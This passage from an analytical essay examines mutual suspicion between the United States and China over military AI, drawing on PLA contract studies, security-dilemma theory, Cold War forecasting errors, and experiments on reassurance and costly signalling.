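Translation adds to the uncertainty. Some requests about space use the Chinese word *mubiao*, which can mean a target to attack or an object for a computer to detect. Probasco and colleagues explain this ambiguity and say they leaned toward including doubtful cases. A reader who sees only the English phrase "space target detection" could easily conclude that China was preparing to shoot down satellites. China has destroyed one of its own satellites in a test, so the suspicion has some basis, but the word adds little evidence for it.

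### Whose companies count as military?

Chinese leaders have tried to connect civilian and military industry since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defense policy. Beijing also wants the policy to make military suppliers compete. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) notes that Beijing now uses the term less often in public, although its goals haven't changed.

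This policy gives American analysts a reason to treat any Chinese AI company as part of the military. The Cipher Brief writes that China "can put its tech sector to work for its military tomorrow", citing DeepSeek's role in the PLA's effort to modernize its health care. An army hospital belongs to the military, but its use of a language model reveals little about plans for war.

McFaul and colleagues tested how far the policy had gone by examining 2,857 notices of AI contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The answer depends heavily on what counts as a military supplier. In their data, 3,789 organizations bid for at least one contract and 1,560 won at least one, but only 338 won two or more when subsidiaries were counted with their parents. Counting every bidder therefore gives about 11 times as many suppliers as counting only repeat winners.

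About three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners reported no state ownership, but 11 of the 15 most successful were state-owned firms or research institutions tied to defense. The 2021 study concluded that military-civil fusion was "paying real dividends". McFaul and colleagues more cautiously wrote that it was unclear whether the policy had brought in the newer companies. These companies' websites often present civilian and military customers as two ways to grow, as one would expect of ordinary businesses, but many of the companies almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

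McFaul and colleagues call these companies "nontraditional vendors", a term they took from the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board had published a report on how to bring more of these companies into American defense, so Washington is trying to do much of what alarms it when China does the same.

Chinese analysts can build a similar case about American companies. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, and OpenAI has one too. The 2,090 Chinese notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each, so Anthropic's contract alone was worth more than a third of the total. A Chinese official who knew only the published figures might well conclude that American laboratories are more closely tied to the military than Chinese ones. The figures don't establish that, because the largest Chinese contracts may be secret.

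Hegseth chose Elon Musk to help lead a Pentagon study of future warfare, and Musk's company SpaceX owns Colossus 2, an enormous data center in Tennessee. An American who counts China Telecom's servers as capacity the PLA might borrow should expect a Chinese analyst to think the same about Colossus 2 and the US military.

In both countries, contracts can suggest a closer connection to combat than exists. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons. After Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Mao's complaint that Washington makes technology companies serve military aims is partly right, because the government did punish a refusal. But Anthropic could refuse in public and go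 to court, which would be far more dangerous for a Chinese company in a dispute with the PLA.

### Where the mirror image breaks down

The two armed forces differ most clearly over Taiwan. The PLA is preparing for a possible invasion of an island that Beijing doesn't govern, and American forces are preparing to help stop one. An American who calls the first offensive and the second defensive isn't simply showing bias. But Beijing considers Taiwan already part of China. A defense ministry spokesperson quoted by Xinhua (2025) said that China does not engage in aggression or territorial expansion but will "never give up our legitimate rights and interests". The spokesperson could sincerely believe both claims and still support an invasion. The two sides disagree about who owns the island, and understanding each other's motives better wouldn't resolve that.

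Geography also gives similar technology different purposes. China would want to detect American submarines near its coast even if it only wanted to defend itself, but it would also need to find them before sending an invasion fleet across the Taiwan Strait.

The PLA's doctrine makes some of its purchases look aggressive. The Pentagon thinks the PLA's main theory of war is probably "system destruction", which means paralyzing an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command posts. An army that plans to strike such targets early could make a crisis more dangerous, even if it meant to fight only in self-defense. But according to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA also has a less threatening reason to want AI, because it sees decision software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its own officer corps. An American who assumed that China wanted the software only to attack faster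 would miss this motive.

Both governments say that people must stay in control of military AI, but they say so in different kinds of documents. A Pentagon directive requires that autonomous weapons let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review some of those weapons before development and again before deployment. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) describes Chinese policy as similar and somewhat more regulatory. However, the Chinese papers it cites are diplomatic proposals addressed to all countries, not orders to the PLA.

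Qi, who teaches international relations at Peking University, sees much of the pattern that the security dilemma predicts, in which each side treats the other's new systems as pressure and spends more to catch up. But he argues that this "is not simply a 'security dilemma'", because both countries hope to use AI to change the status quo in their favor. If he is right, the competition is closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma than a Stag Hunt, and reassurance would not be enough to stop it. His claim about China is notable coming from a Chinese scholar, because Chinese officials describe their country's policy as purely defensive.

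The two governments have still agreed about one military use of AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence of peaceful intentions, because neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine and neither country can check whether the other keeps the promise. But it does show that each government could believe the other shared its fear of an accident, which neither usually assumes when explaining the other's drones.

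Qi thinks the harder problem is that AI will enter nuclear decisions at many earlier points. A president might keep sole control of the launch order but rely on software that mistakes a harmless signal for an attack. AI could also make it easier to find the submarines and mobile missiles that a country counts on to survive a first strike. The weaker side might then fear that it had to use its weapons or lose them, whatever the other side intended.

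### Software that interprets the rival

Probasco and colleagues found that some of the PLA's requests are for software that would automate part of the interpreting by gathering news, social media and business data from around the world to predict political tensions and social unrest. They warn that relying on such systems could complicate the signals governments send each other in a crisis.

Such a system could correct some human errors, for example by counting a rival's acts of restraint as carefully as its threats. But if it learned from analysts who had read every American concession as weakness, it would probably repeat their mistake faster and while appearing objective. It would also have to interpret a speech about "dominance" that an American official gave mainly to impress an audience at home. Probasco and colleagues want Washington to discuss such systems with Beijing, although they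 think binding commitments are unlikely.

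## How can bias be told apart from justified suspicion?

No government can be sure what another intends, and a peaceful government may have an aggressive successor. Wrongly trusting a rival can also do far more damage than wrongly suspecting it. Some scholars conclude that governments should assume the worst. If they are right, much of what looks like hawkish bias in Washington and Beijing is prudence.

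### The case for assuming the worst

Offensive realists, most famously the American political scientist John Mearsheimer, think that uncertainty about intentions pushes even cautious states to seek as much power as they can. Ashford (2021), in *Assumption #1*, contrasts them with defensive realists, who blame more of the conflict on misperception. If the offensive realists are right, the United States and China would compete over AI even if neither misjudged the other. Jervis accepts part of the offensive realists' argument, because leaders who are content with the status quo can change their minds and cannot bind their successors. If China built a chip industry out of fear, a later leader could still use it for conquest.

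*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asked how two governments that both reason well could end up fighting. War is costly, so both would gain by agreeing beforehand on roughly what the fighting would decide. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 to each of them. The stronger has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. The stronger country can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and the weaker 40 − 10 = 30. Any agreement that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war.

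Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might miss such an agreement. One is private information. Each government knows more than its rival about its own forces and willingness to fight, and it can get better terms by exaggerating both. The rival can't tell an honest claim of strength from a bluff, so it may reasonably disbelieve the claim.

The other reason is a commitment problem, in which an agreement would benefit both sides but one of them would later gain by breaking it. Suppose the stronger country's chance of winning will rise to 90 percent next year. It could then expect 80 from a war, so the weaker country could get at most 20 from a settlement. The weaker country does better to fight now for 30. Promising the weaker country 40 next year would prevent the war and benefit both sides, but the stronger country would have no reason to keep the promise.

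*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence and argues that the commitment problem is the greater danger. A country about to fall permanently behind would have to rely on its rival's promises, which nobody could enforce, so it might attack first even if it judged the rival's present intentions accurately.

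Fearon shows that governments can fight without being biased, but he deliberately considers only rational leaders, so he doesn't show that real governments are unbiased. He also notes that the security dilemma alone doesn't explain why a war starts. If a government arms without expecting its rival to attack, we still need to know why the two couldn't clear up the misunderstanding. Attribution bias is one possible answer, since a government that is sure of its rival's character won't think there is a misunderstanding.

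### Caution does not require exaggeration

A government can prepare for a danger it considers unlikely, so the need to prepare for the worst does not justify believing that the worst is likely.

Suppose American officials are deciding how to protect the country in case China uses its computing power for coercion. They think there is a 10 percent chance that Chinese leaders already intend this. If the leaders don't, there is a one in nine chance that they or their successors will change their minds, which adds another 10 percentage points. The total of 20 percent therefore already allows for changing intentions. The officials compare three policies, using invented costs:

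| Policy | Cost of the policy | Loss if China uses coercion | Expected total if the chance is 20% | Expected total if the chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Moderate precautions, such as stronger network defenses | 5 | 40 | 13 | 29 |
| A near-total technology embargo | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

If there is a 20 percent chance that China will use coercion, moderate precautions are the best choice, even though China probably never will. They remain the best choice for any estimate between about 8 and 50 percent. An official who correctly believes the chance is 20 percent and one who exaggerates it to 45 percent would therefore recommend the same policy, and nobody could tell from the policy which of them was biased.

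An official who puts the chance at 60 percent would choose the embargo. If the real chance is 20 percent, the embargo costs nearly twice as much as moderate precautions, and more than doing nothing. Assuming the worst is therefore not always the cautious choice. These figures understate the embargo's cost because they leave out the possibility that it would frighten China into becoming more dangerous.

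Ashford, who doubts that China and Russia are determined to overturn the existing order, admits she could be wrong. She recommends measures that would be useful either way, such as planning more for defense and relying less on American troops stationed near a rival. Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants* (2026), an Australian commentary, similarly urges Australia to prepare for risk without assuming that China is hostile.

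### What weapons can reveal about aims

Hawkish bias is an error in the estimate, so it matters what evidence officials could use to make a better one. Jervis thought that a rival's weapons could sometimes provide it, depending on two variables. One is whether attack or defense has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to protect one's own. The other is whether preparations for attack look different from preparations for defense. Together they produce four possible worlds:

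| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Doubly dangerous, because peaceful states act like aggressors | States alarm each other, but all can be fairly secure |
| Preparations look different | Aggression may succeed, but others get a warning | Doubly stable |

Suspicion can rest on good evidence when preparing to attack looks different from preparing to defend. In January 1939 Benito Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. He had good reason to favor a dispositional explanation, because he had considered the situational one, that Germany feared attack, and found that it didn't fit.

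Similar reasoning led Japan to suspect the United States in 1930. Japan wanted 70 percent as many heavy cruisers as the United States, but American negotiators would not accept more than 60 percent. A Japanese spokesman said the difference would make an American attack possible, so Japan took the refusal as a sign that Washington wanted to keep that option. American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters, so the Japanese were right about the effect even if they were wrong about the motive.

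Jervis also notes that governments worry more about a new railway near a border if it has no commercial value, because only an army could want it. This test almost never works for AI, because a data center has commercial value wherever a company builds it. Its construction is therefore neither a clear warning nor much reassurance.

*Dual Use Deception*, by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains why this makes agreements difficult. If civilian and military uses of a technology look alike, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to verify limits on it. They may refuse such inspections if the technology is used throughout their armed forces and economy, because inspectors would see too much else. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* uses their work to compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and has an obvious purpose, but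 a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the purpose of an AI cluster is similarly hard to identify.

Governments also don't know whether AI favors attack or defense. A program that finds software flaws helps attackers exploit them and defenders fix them, and the balance may change with the next model. Jervis could not settle the question even for tanks. The first studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggested that cheap antitank missiles had given defense the advantage, but later studies cast doubt on this. Jervis could at least draw on a recent war fought with visible weapons, whereas the United States and China have never fought each other with AI.

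Private ownership also makes spending a less reliable clue to a state's aims. Jervis thought that when offensive and defensive weapons look alike, the amount a state spends on them is still important evidence of what it intends, although a frightened state might also spend heavily. But companies build most AI infrastructure in the hope of profit, so a rise in American or Chinese spending may show only that investors expect more customers.

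AI therefore belongs in the upper row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive preparations look alike, but nobody knows whether it favors attack or defense. What governments believe about this may matter as much as the truth. Before the First World War, European leaders hurried to mobilize because they thought attack had a great advantage, but trench warfare favored defense. Leaders who believe that whoever automates AI research first will win everything could make the same mistake, and then even peaceful ones would act like aggressors.

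### Does China want to replace the United States?

If purchases reveal so little, analysts have to rely more on what a government says and how it behaves in other disputes. In *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) studied 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi Jinping's speeches to see how Chinese leaders used the phrases "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They concluded that China is a status quo power, meaning one that broadly accepts the existing international order, and that it cares mainly about the survival of its regime, its borders and its foreign trade. They trace most of its territorial concerns to at least the nineteenth century and argue that its aims have not grown with its power.

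Many prominent Americans disagree. Rush Doshi, who helped shape the Biden administration's China policy, has written that China wants to displace the United States as world leader. He is also one of the critics in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), a set of letters replying to Kang and colleagues. According to one letter, even if China's goals have stayed the same, it has become readier to take risks as its power has grown, as clashes with its neighbors show. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall object that counting mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses to attack it. The complaints about "certain countries" in the Qiushi essay of November 2026 are a good example.

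The most basic objection is that words are weak evidence of aims. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, writes that the data show only "what China says it wants". A reader commenting on Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter article defending the study, argues that rising empires have usually claimed to be protecting trade or resisting someone else's empire, so China's official language would probably look much the same whether or not China wanted to dominate.

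Pekingnology replies that Beijing also teaches the peaceful message in schools and to Party members, which makes it politically harder to contradict openly later. This makes the message somewhat more credible, though the government could change what schools teach. The newsletter is more persuasive when it argues that analysts should treat both China's peaceful statements and its threats as evidence, since many dismiss the former as propaganda but take the latter at face value. Analysts who considered both would find that Beijing rejects hegemony in general but will use coercion over a short list of issues, and reserves the right to use force against Taiwan. They could then investigate whether that list is growing.

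Part of the argument is about the meaning of "revisionist", the usual term for a state that wants to change the existing order. Kang and colleagues stress that China's claim to Taiwan is old and that the region accepts it. But a country with limited, long-standing aims can still be dangerous to anyone in the way. Taiwan governs itself, so conquering it would overturn the status quo however old the claim is.

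Dodge and Hochberg (2026) are much more certain in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organization that takes a hard line on defense. They describe China's intentions as revisionist and believe that it supports international AI controls because it plans to cheat and because it is behind, so slowing everyone else down would help it catch up. The second reason would explain China's position by itself, since a weaker competitor would want limits on the leader whether or not it planned to cheat.

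Dodge and Hochberg base the charge of cheating on China's record in trade agreements and on German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. These cases are relevant evidence about how often such promises fail, and a good reason to demand verification. But they also think meaningful verification is almost impossible, so probably no Chinese offer would reassure them. If China rejected limits on AI, they would presumably see that as hostile too.

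Scobell and He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, take a position between these two. They think China poses a serious challenge but has no detailed plan for world domination. They fault American analysts for measuring China's capabilities and assuming it intends to use them in the worst way. They argue that Beijing fears an American plot to break up the country and end Communist Party rule, and sees nearly everything it does as a reaction. Even if they are right, a government with that fear could be very hard to reassure.

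### Does the United States want to hold China down?

According to Scobell and He, Chinese leaders make the same mistake about America, inferring hostile aims from its military power, alliances and cultural influence. Much of the Chinese public is also suspicious. In a 2024 Tsinghua University survey, 87.5 percent of Chinese respondents said America's goal was to contain China's development. Yet about 80 percent had a neutral or positive view of American citizens, so a general dislike of Americans doesn't explain the suspicion.

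The American record supports more than one interpretation. The 2026 National Defense Strategy says that "a decent peace" with China is possible, while the AI Action Plan calls for unchallenged dominance. Dodge and Hochberg dismiss the talk of peace and want Washington to deny AI capability to China "as broadly as possible". They are outsiders criticizing their government for not sharing their view, though a Chinese analyst could quote them as proof of American intentions.

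Fear can also produce a policy that looks like a bid for dominance. Jervis describes governments that believe they are safe only if their rivals are insecure. If Washington believed this about AI, it would try to keep China behind forever, and China would suffer the same harm as if Washington wanted to be first for its own sake.

Each side also accuses the other of changing the status quo over Taiwan. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced an $11 billion arms package for the island, the largest ever. American officials can say that the weapons preserve the status quo by deterring an invasion. Beijing sees them as part of a gradual revival of the old military alliance between Washington and Taipei.

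### Errors in both directions

The Cold War offers a better record of mistakes, because historians can compare what Americans expected the Soviet Union to build with what it built. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American officials expected it to deploy intercontinental missiles faster than the United States. It didn't, and the "missile gap" became the standard example of an exaggerated threat. The mistake wasn't entirely due to bias, because Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev deliberately exaggerated the size of his missile program. He had the incentive to misrepresent that Fearon describes.

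Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, challenged the belief that American officials always overestimated Soviet forces. Wohlstetter, an American strategist, pointed out that the missile gap lasted only about three years. During the same period, officials had greatly underestimated the number of shorter-range Soviet missiles aimed at Europe. He then collected 51 long-term forecasts that defense secretaries had made between 1962 and 1971 and compared them with the number of weapons the Soviet Union actually deployed. Most forecasts gave a range, so he also calculated the midpoint:

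| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Midpoint too high | Average midpoint as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

Even the top of the range exceeded the actual number in only nine of the 51 forecasts. The figures also understate the error, because many of the missiles were already in place or under construction when the officials made their forecasts. The Soviet Union added about three times as many new launchers for intercontinental missiles as the midpoint forecasts had implied, and twice as many for submarine-launched missiles.

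Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over the missile gap, when officials had overestimated Soviet missile numbers, had pushed them toward underestimating those numbers. Many Americans also believed that a couple of hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack, and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. When construction paused, perhaps because of bad weather, some observers said the buildup was ending. Officials didn't seem to learn from earlier errors as new information came in.

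Most of the 51 forecasts missed the same few Soviet programs, so they are not 51 separate mistakes. They also concern numbers of weapons, so they are weak evidence of whether officials thought the Soviet Union was aggressive. Wohlstetter adds that an exaggerated threat doesn't always lead to a buildup. It can also support a dovish policy. For example, Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, argued against a large missile defense partly because the Soviet Union could overwhelm it.

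American opinion soon swung back. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was adding about 500 warheads a year to its intercontinental missiles, and some intelligence projections put the total as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. Many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) concludes that the United States seriously overestimated these Soviet missiles and that the window never existed.

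A study limited to forecasts from the late 1950s would have found a hawkish error, while one limited to the 1960s would have found a dovish error. American judgments of China may be similarly mixed. Scobell and He argue that Washington underestimated Beijing's resolve in April 2025, when the United States imposed tariffs of 125 percent and expected China to give in. China retaliated with tariffs and restrictions on rare earths. They think Washington is now overestimating China's intentions toward Taiwan. The first error is easy to verify because the outcome of the tariff dispute is largely known, but the second is still a matter of opinion.

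### Four tests for bias

Four questions are useful for checking how people arrive at estimates of China's aims, since nobody can check the estimates themselves against the right answer.

An analyst can check whether they would judge their own country the same way by swapping the countries' names in a report and seeing whether the conclusion still seems reasonable. If it doesn't, the original conclusion isn't necessarily biased, because the countries differ in ways that matter, such as how safely a company can refuse military work. But the analyst should be able to name the difference and explain why it changes the conclusion.

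**Do forecasts err in one direction?** A single wrong forecast could result from bad luck or a rival's deception, so this test needs a long series of dated predictions. The predictions should also follow from the motive in question. For example, people who believed that Beijing was racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) had no reason to expect it to hold back American chips.

**Does restraint change the estimate?** The earlier example using Bayes' rule showed that it should. An official can avoid explaining restraint away by writing down beforehand what would count as reassuring. Restraint deserves little credit if it requires no sacrifice from the rival, and suspicion should rise if a rival exploits the other side's restraint. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argues that Moscow did this, noting that Russia did not match American restraint in nuclear testing. It makes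 a similar argument about missile defense, which the two sides limited by treaty in 1972. But American restraint in that period was only partial. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, the Senate approved the arms agreements of 1972 only in exchange for an extensive program to modernize American weapons.

A statement is poor evidence of bias if the speaker's incentives alone would explain it. Statements that hurt the speaker's own cause, such as Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted", are more informative.

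Applied to the public record on AI, the tests give mixed results:

| Test | American judgments of China | Chinese judgments of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Same act, same judgment? | Often not. House chairmen condemned China's open models as a way to create dependence but wanted American ones to spread. | Often not. Beijing gave security reasons for its rare-earth controls but called the same American reason a pretext. |
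| Errors in one direction? | No. Eric Schmidt expected too much of Chinese AI by 2020, while others scoffed at China's plan. | Unknown, because few dated Chinese forecasts are public. |
| Does restraint count? | Not much among hawks. Dodge and Hochberg treat China's offers of AI controls as a plan to cheat. | Not much in public. The defense ministry answered a softer American strategy with familiar accusations. |
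| Do incentives explain the words? | Often. Talk of a race helps to win budgets and lighter regulation. | Often. Officials repeat the Party's line and want better terms in trade talks. |

The top row is the best evidence of bias on both sides, but the bottom row weakens that evidence because officials may apply a double standard deliberately. The third row has a similar problem, since a ministry that privately welcomed a concession might still complain about it in public to get another one.

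A claim can fail these tests and still be true, since an analyst who ignores every sign of restraint may be facing a rival that really is aggressive. The tests are more useful for deciding how much confidence a claim deserves. The American belief that China is building the ability to invade Taiwan does fairly well, because it rests on years of expensive military preparation and Beijing's open refusal to rule out force. The belief that the Chinese government is racing to AGI does worse, because its supporters have not explained why the government would turn away the chips.

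The evidence also supports Beijing's belief that Washington wants to slow Chinese technology. Jake Sullivan announced the goal of keeping as large a lead as possible, even though the administration had strong reasons to describe its controls as narrow. The further claim that American security fears are only a pretext is much weaker, because Chinese laboratories do supply China's armed forces and Beijing restricts its own exports to foreign militaries out of the same concern.

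## What makes readings of a rival more accurate?

Tests for bias help an official decide how much to trust a judgment about China or the United States, but a judgment that passes them can still be wrong. The most common advice for improving these judgments is to try harder to see the world as the rival does.

### Effort without accuracy

Landau-Wells's experiment on fears of climate change and illegal immigration casts doubt on the assumption, usual among scholars who give this advice, that leaders misread rivals because they don't make the effort. People who did not share a fear tried to guess the reasons for it and still failed. Guessers who were better at recognizing the worried people's emotions were also better at recognizing the threats those people saw, but only if the guessers already shared the worry.

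Someone who guesses wrong about another person may then respond in a way that would be sensible if the guess were right. The participants only answered a survey, so the experiment can't show whether practice and feedback would have improved their guesses.

Perspective taking can still change which policies people support. In *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves (2023) ran three waves of a survey experiment with 6,292 respondents. Respondents read about an agreement on climate change or nuclear nonproliferation, with either China or India as the partner. Prompting them to "step into" the other country's perspective modestly increased support for cooperation. The whole effect came from people with weak attachments to a political party, regardless of the issue or partner. Political appointees rarely have weak party attachments, so the prompt might have little effect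 on the people who write chip rules.

Support for an agreement also doesn't show that a person understands the partner, since they could have imagined a friendlier China than the real one. Casler and Groves think the prompt works by making people consider more aspects of an issue. That could improve a decision even if they still misjudged the partner, but it offers less protection in a dispute, where the same prompt made Chinese respondents more willing to escalate.

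### Asking instead of imagining

Abbe recommends "perspective seeking", which means collecting information about the other side's view and using it to test one's own assumptions. Beijing, for example, left roughly 600,000 Nvidia chips in storage in Hong Kong. An American analyst could guess at the reason for the delay by imagining being Xi Jinping, but that guess would rest on the analyst's own assumptions. The analyst could test those assumptions by finding out which companies received import approval, what regulators told the others, and how Chinese engineers discussed the decision among themselves.

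Such research requires skills that both countries lack. Few Americans speak a Chinese language, few Chinese speak English, and travel between the two countries has fallen since 2020. Abbe wants the United States to pay for language courses, study abroad and placements in foreign militaries, and to teach officials about the cultures and history of their rivals. Washington built such programs for earlier wars, including those in Iraq and Afghanistan, and cut them back when its priorities changed. Abbe also suggests recruiting people who grew up with two cultures and measuring candidates' need for closure.

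For people already in the job, Abbe recommends routine checks on their reasoning. In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed and works out why. Another exercise, the "four ways of seeing", asks how each side sees itself and how it sees the other. Applied to the American rule of November 2026 against remote access to chips, it might produce these entries:

| | Washington's view | Beijing's view |
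|---|---|---|
| Of the United States | It is closing a gap in its controls | It is coercing other countries to hold China back |
| Of China | It is getting around the controls, perhaps for its armed forces | It is renting computers that it could legally rent |

An American team can fill in the left-hand column by asking colleagues, but if it fills in the right-hand column from imagination, it repeats the exercise that failed in Landau-Wells's experiment.

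Most of these proposals rest on research about bias in general, which is weaker support than a trial with officials. For example, the evidence for Abbe's advice to slow decisions down is mixed, because reflection made people more suspicious in one experiment and more diplomatic in another. Recruiting people with varied backgrounds may not help by itself, since diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones, though those groups varied more in background than in knowledge of a rival. An agency could run its own trial by having trained and untrained analysts forecast Chinese decisions, such as whether Beijing will admit the stored chips by a certain month, and comparing their scores.

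A rival can plant false information, which is a risk when seeking information about the rival but not when imagining its perspective. The most useful information is therefore behavior that a hostile state would find hard to fake.

### Reassurance in the laboratory

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that two peaceful states can always find such behavior, however little they trust each other at first. One of them takes a risk that a hostile state would not think worthwhile, and the other draws the right conclusion. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this theory with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played a two-round game for money. Each player was secretly either "benign", with the preferences of the Stag Hunt, or "hostile", with those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The second round paid:

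| Type of player | Both cooperate | Only this player cooperates | Only the other cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | $1.00 | $0 | $0.67 | $0.33 |
| Hostile | $0.67 | $0 | $1.00 | $0.33 |

The first round paid *k* times these amounts, where *k* ranged from 0.2 to 2. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. After the first round, they saw what their partner had done, guessed their partner's type and played again.

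The size of *k* determines whether cooperating in the first round reveals that a player is benign. Suppose one partner in three is benign, and benign players cooperate in the first round while hostile ones don't. A hostile player who pretends to be benign gives up 33*k* cents in the first round, whatever the partner does. Pretending earns an extra 67 cents in the second round if the partner is benign, or about 22 cents on average. It therefore loses money on average once *k* exceeds about two-thirds.

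A benign player who cooperates also loses 33*k* cents if the partner is hostile, which happens two times in three. If the partner is benign, the player gains 33*k* cents at once and another 67 cents later. On average, cooperating is worth the risk as long as *k* is below about 2. Between those limits, only benign players should cooperate in the first round, and they should be able to recognize each other.

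The results partly supported the theory. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, benign players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative moves, so cooperation revealed little about whether a player was benign. When the first round was worth twice the second, benign players made nearly 85 percent of the cooperative moves, but few players risked cooperating. Benign pairs ended up cooperating most often when the stakes were between these two levels.

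But prior trust mattered far more than Kydd expected. When only one partner in three was benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at middling stakes. They failed this often even though Yoder and Haynes had deliberately chosen conditions that favored cooperation. Some of the players' caution may have been reasonable, since a benign player who expects other benign players to be timid has less to gain from taking a risk. Still, a single well-chosen gesture would probably not be enough between governments that trust each other as little as Washington and Beijing do.

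### Steady and erratic restraint

When a state repeats a gesture over months or years, the pattern may affect how others interpret it. Han and Chadefaux (2026) studied this with 2,324 American adults in the summer of 2025 for a working paper, *Patterns of Cooperation and Public Opinion on Rapprochement*. Participants imagined that in 2028, after talks with Washington, China cut its artillery sites in the South China Sea from 120 to 57. Everyone who read about a reduction read about the same total, but the pace varied. Participants then predicted whether China would have more or fewer sites a year later, and said whether the United States should send more or fewer warships. The averages below run from −1 (everyone chose more) to 1 (everyone chose fewer).

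| What China did | Expected Chinese sites | Preferred American ships |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction and no talks | −0.41 | −0.29 |
| Steady reduction | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Erratic reduction | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Accelerating reduction | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Slowing reduction | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Reduction at an unstated pace | 0.43 | 0.25 |

Americans were much more optimistic when China made any reduction than when it made none, so these participants did not simply explain Chinese restraint away. But when the pace was erratic, they lost nearly all their willingness to reciprocate. They were hardly more willing when the pace was steady than when it was unstated, which suggests that inconsistency discourages reciprocation more than consistency encourages it.

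The experiment measured how reassured people felt, but its China was imaginary, so there was no correct level of reassurance to compare their answers with. It also presented the reductions as fact, whereas real hawks would dispute them. Some participants may have made an attribution error about the slowing reduction, since a government that removes the easiest sites first will slow down even if its intentions stay the same.

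American chip policy has looked erratic from Beijing, alternating between bans and permissions since April 2025. If Chinese officials react as these Americans did, the permissions earned less goodwill than allowing the same number of chips on a fixed schedule would have.

### What would costly restraint in AI look like?

Yoder and Haynes list some classic signals of peaceful aims, such as cutting military investment, passing up an easy chance to expand, or building mainly defensive weapons. Most of these are hard to translate to AI because the same servers can serve either purpose. A useful signal would have to give up something that a hostile state wants and a peaceful one can spare. The other side would also have to be able to see it, and reversing it would have to be slow or expensive. Some hypothetical examples are:

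| Area | Step | What a hostile state would lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Washington guarantees a fixed supply for several years and deposits money that China keeps if the supply stops | The power to cut China off at will | Some chips might reach the Chinese military |
| Compute | Beijing lets foreign inspectors monitor how it uses its largest clusters | Secret military use of those clusters | Inspectors would see commercial secrets |
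| Military AI | China bases its autonomous landing craft far from the Taiwan Strait | Readiness for a surprise invasion | The craft could return within days or weeks |

The size of each step matters for the same reason as the size of *k*. Even if Beijing's intentions were hostile, it would lose little by opening only Huawei's Horinger data center to inspectors, because Chinese companies rent far more computing power abroad. But even a peaceful government would refuse to open every cluster in the country, because that would give a possible enemy a detailed list of targets. Inspecting several of the largest sites for a trial period might fall between these extremes.

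A step that reassures when one country takes it may not reassure when the other does. If Washington moved its own autonomous craft away from Taiwan, it would be less able to stop an invasion. Even a purely defensive United States would want to keep that ability, so refusing to move the craft would reveal little about American aims.

Promises reveal less about a rival's intentions because they are easy to make and hard to verify. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of a pledge that Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then spoke only of major operations. Under either version, an outsider can't see whether an officer or a program chose a target, and a software update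 could quickly remove the officer from the decision.

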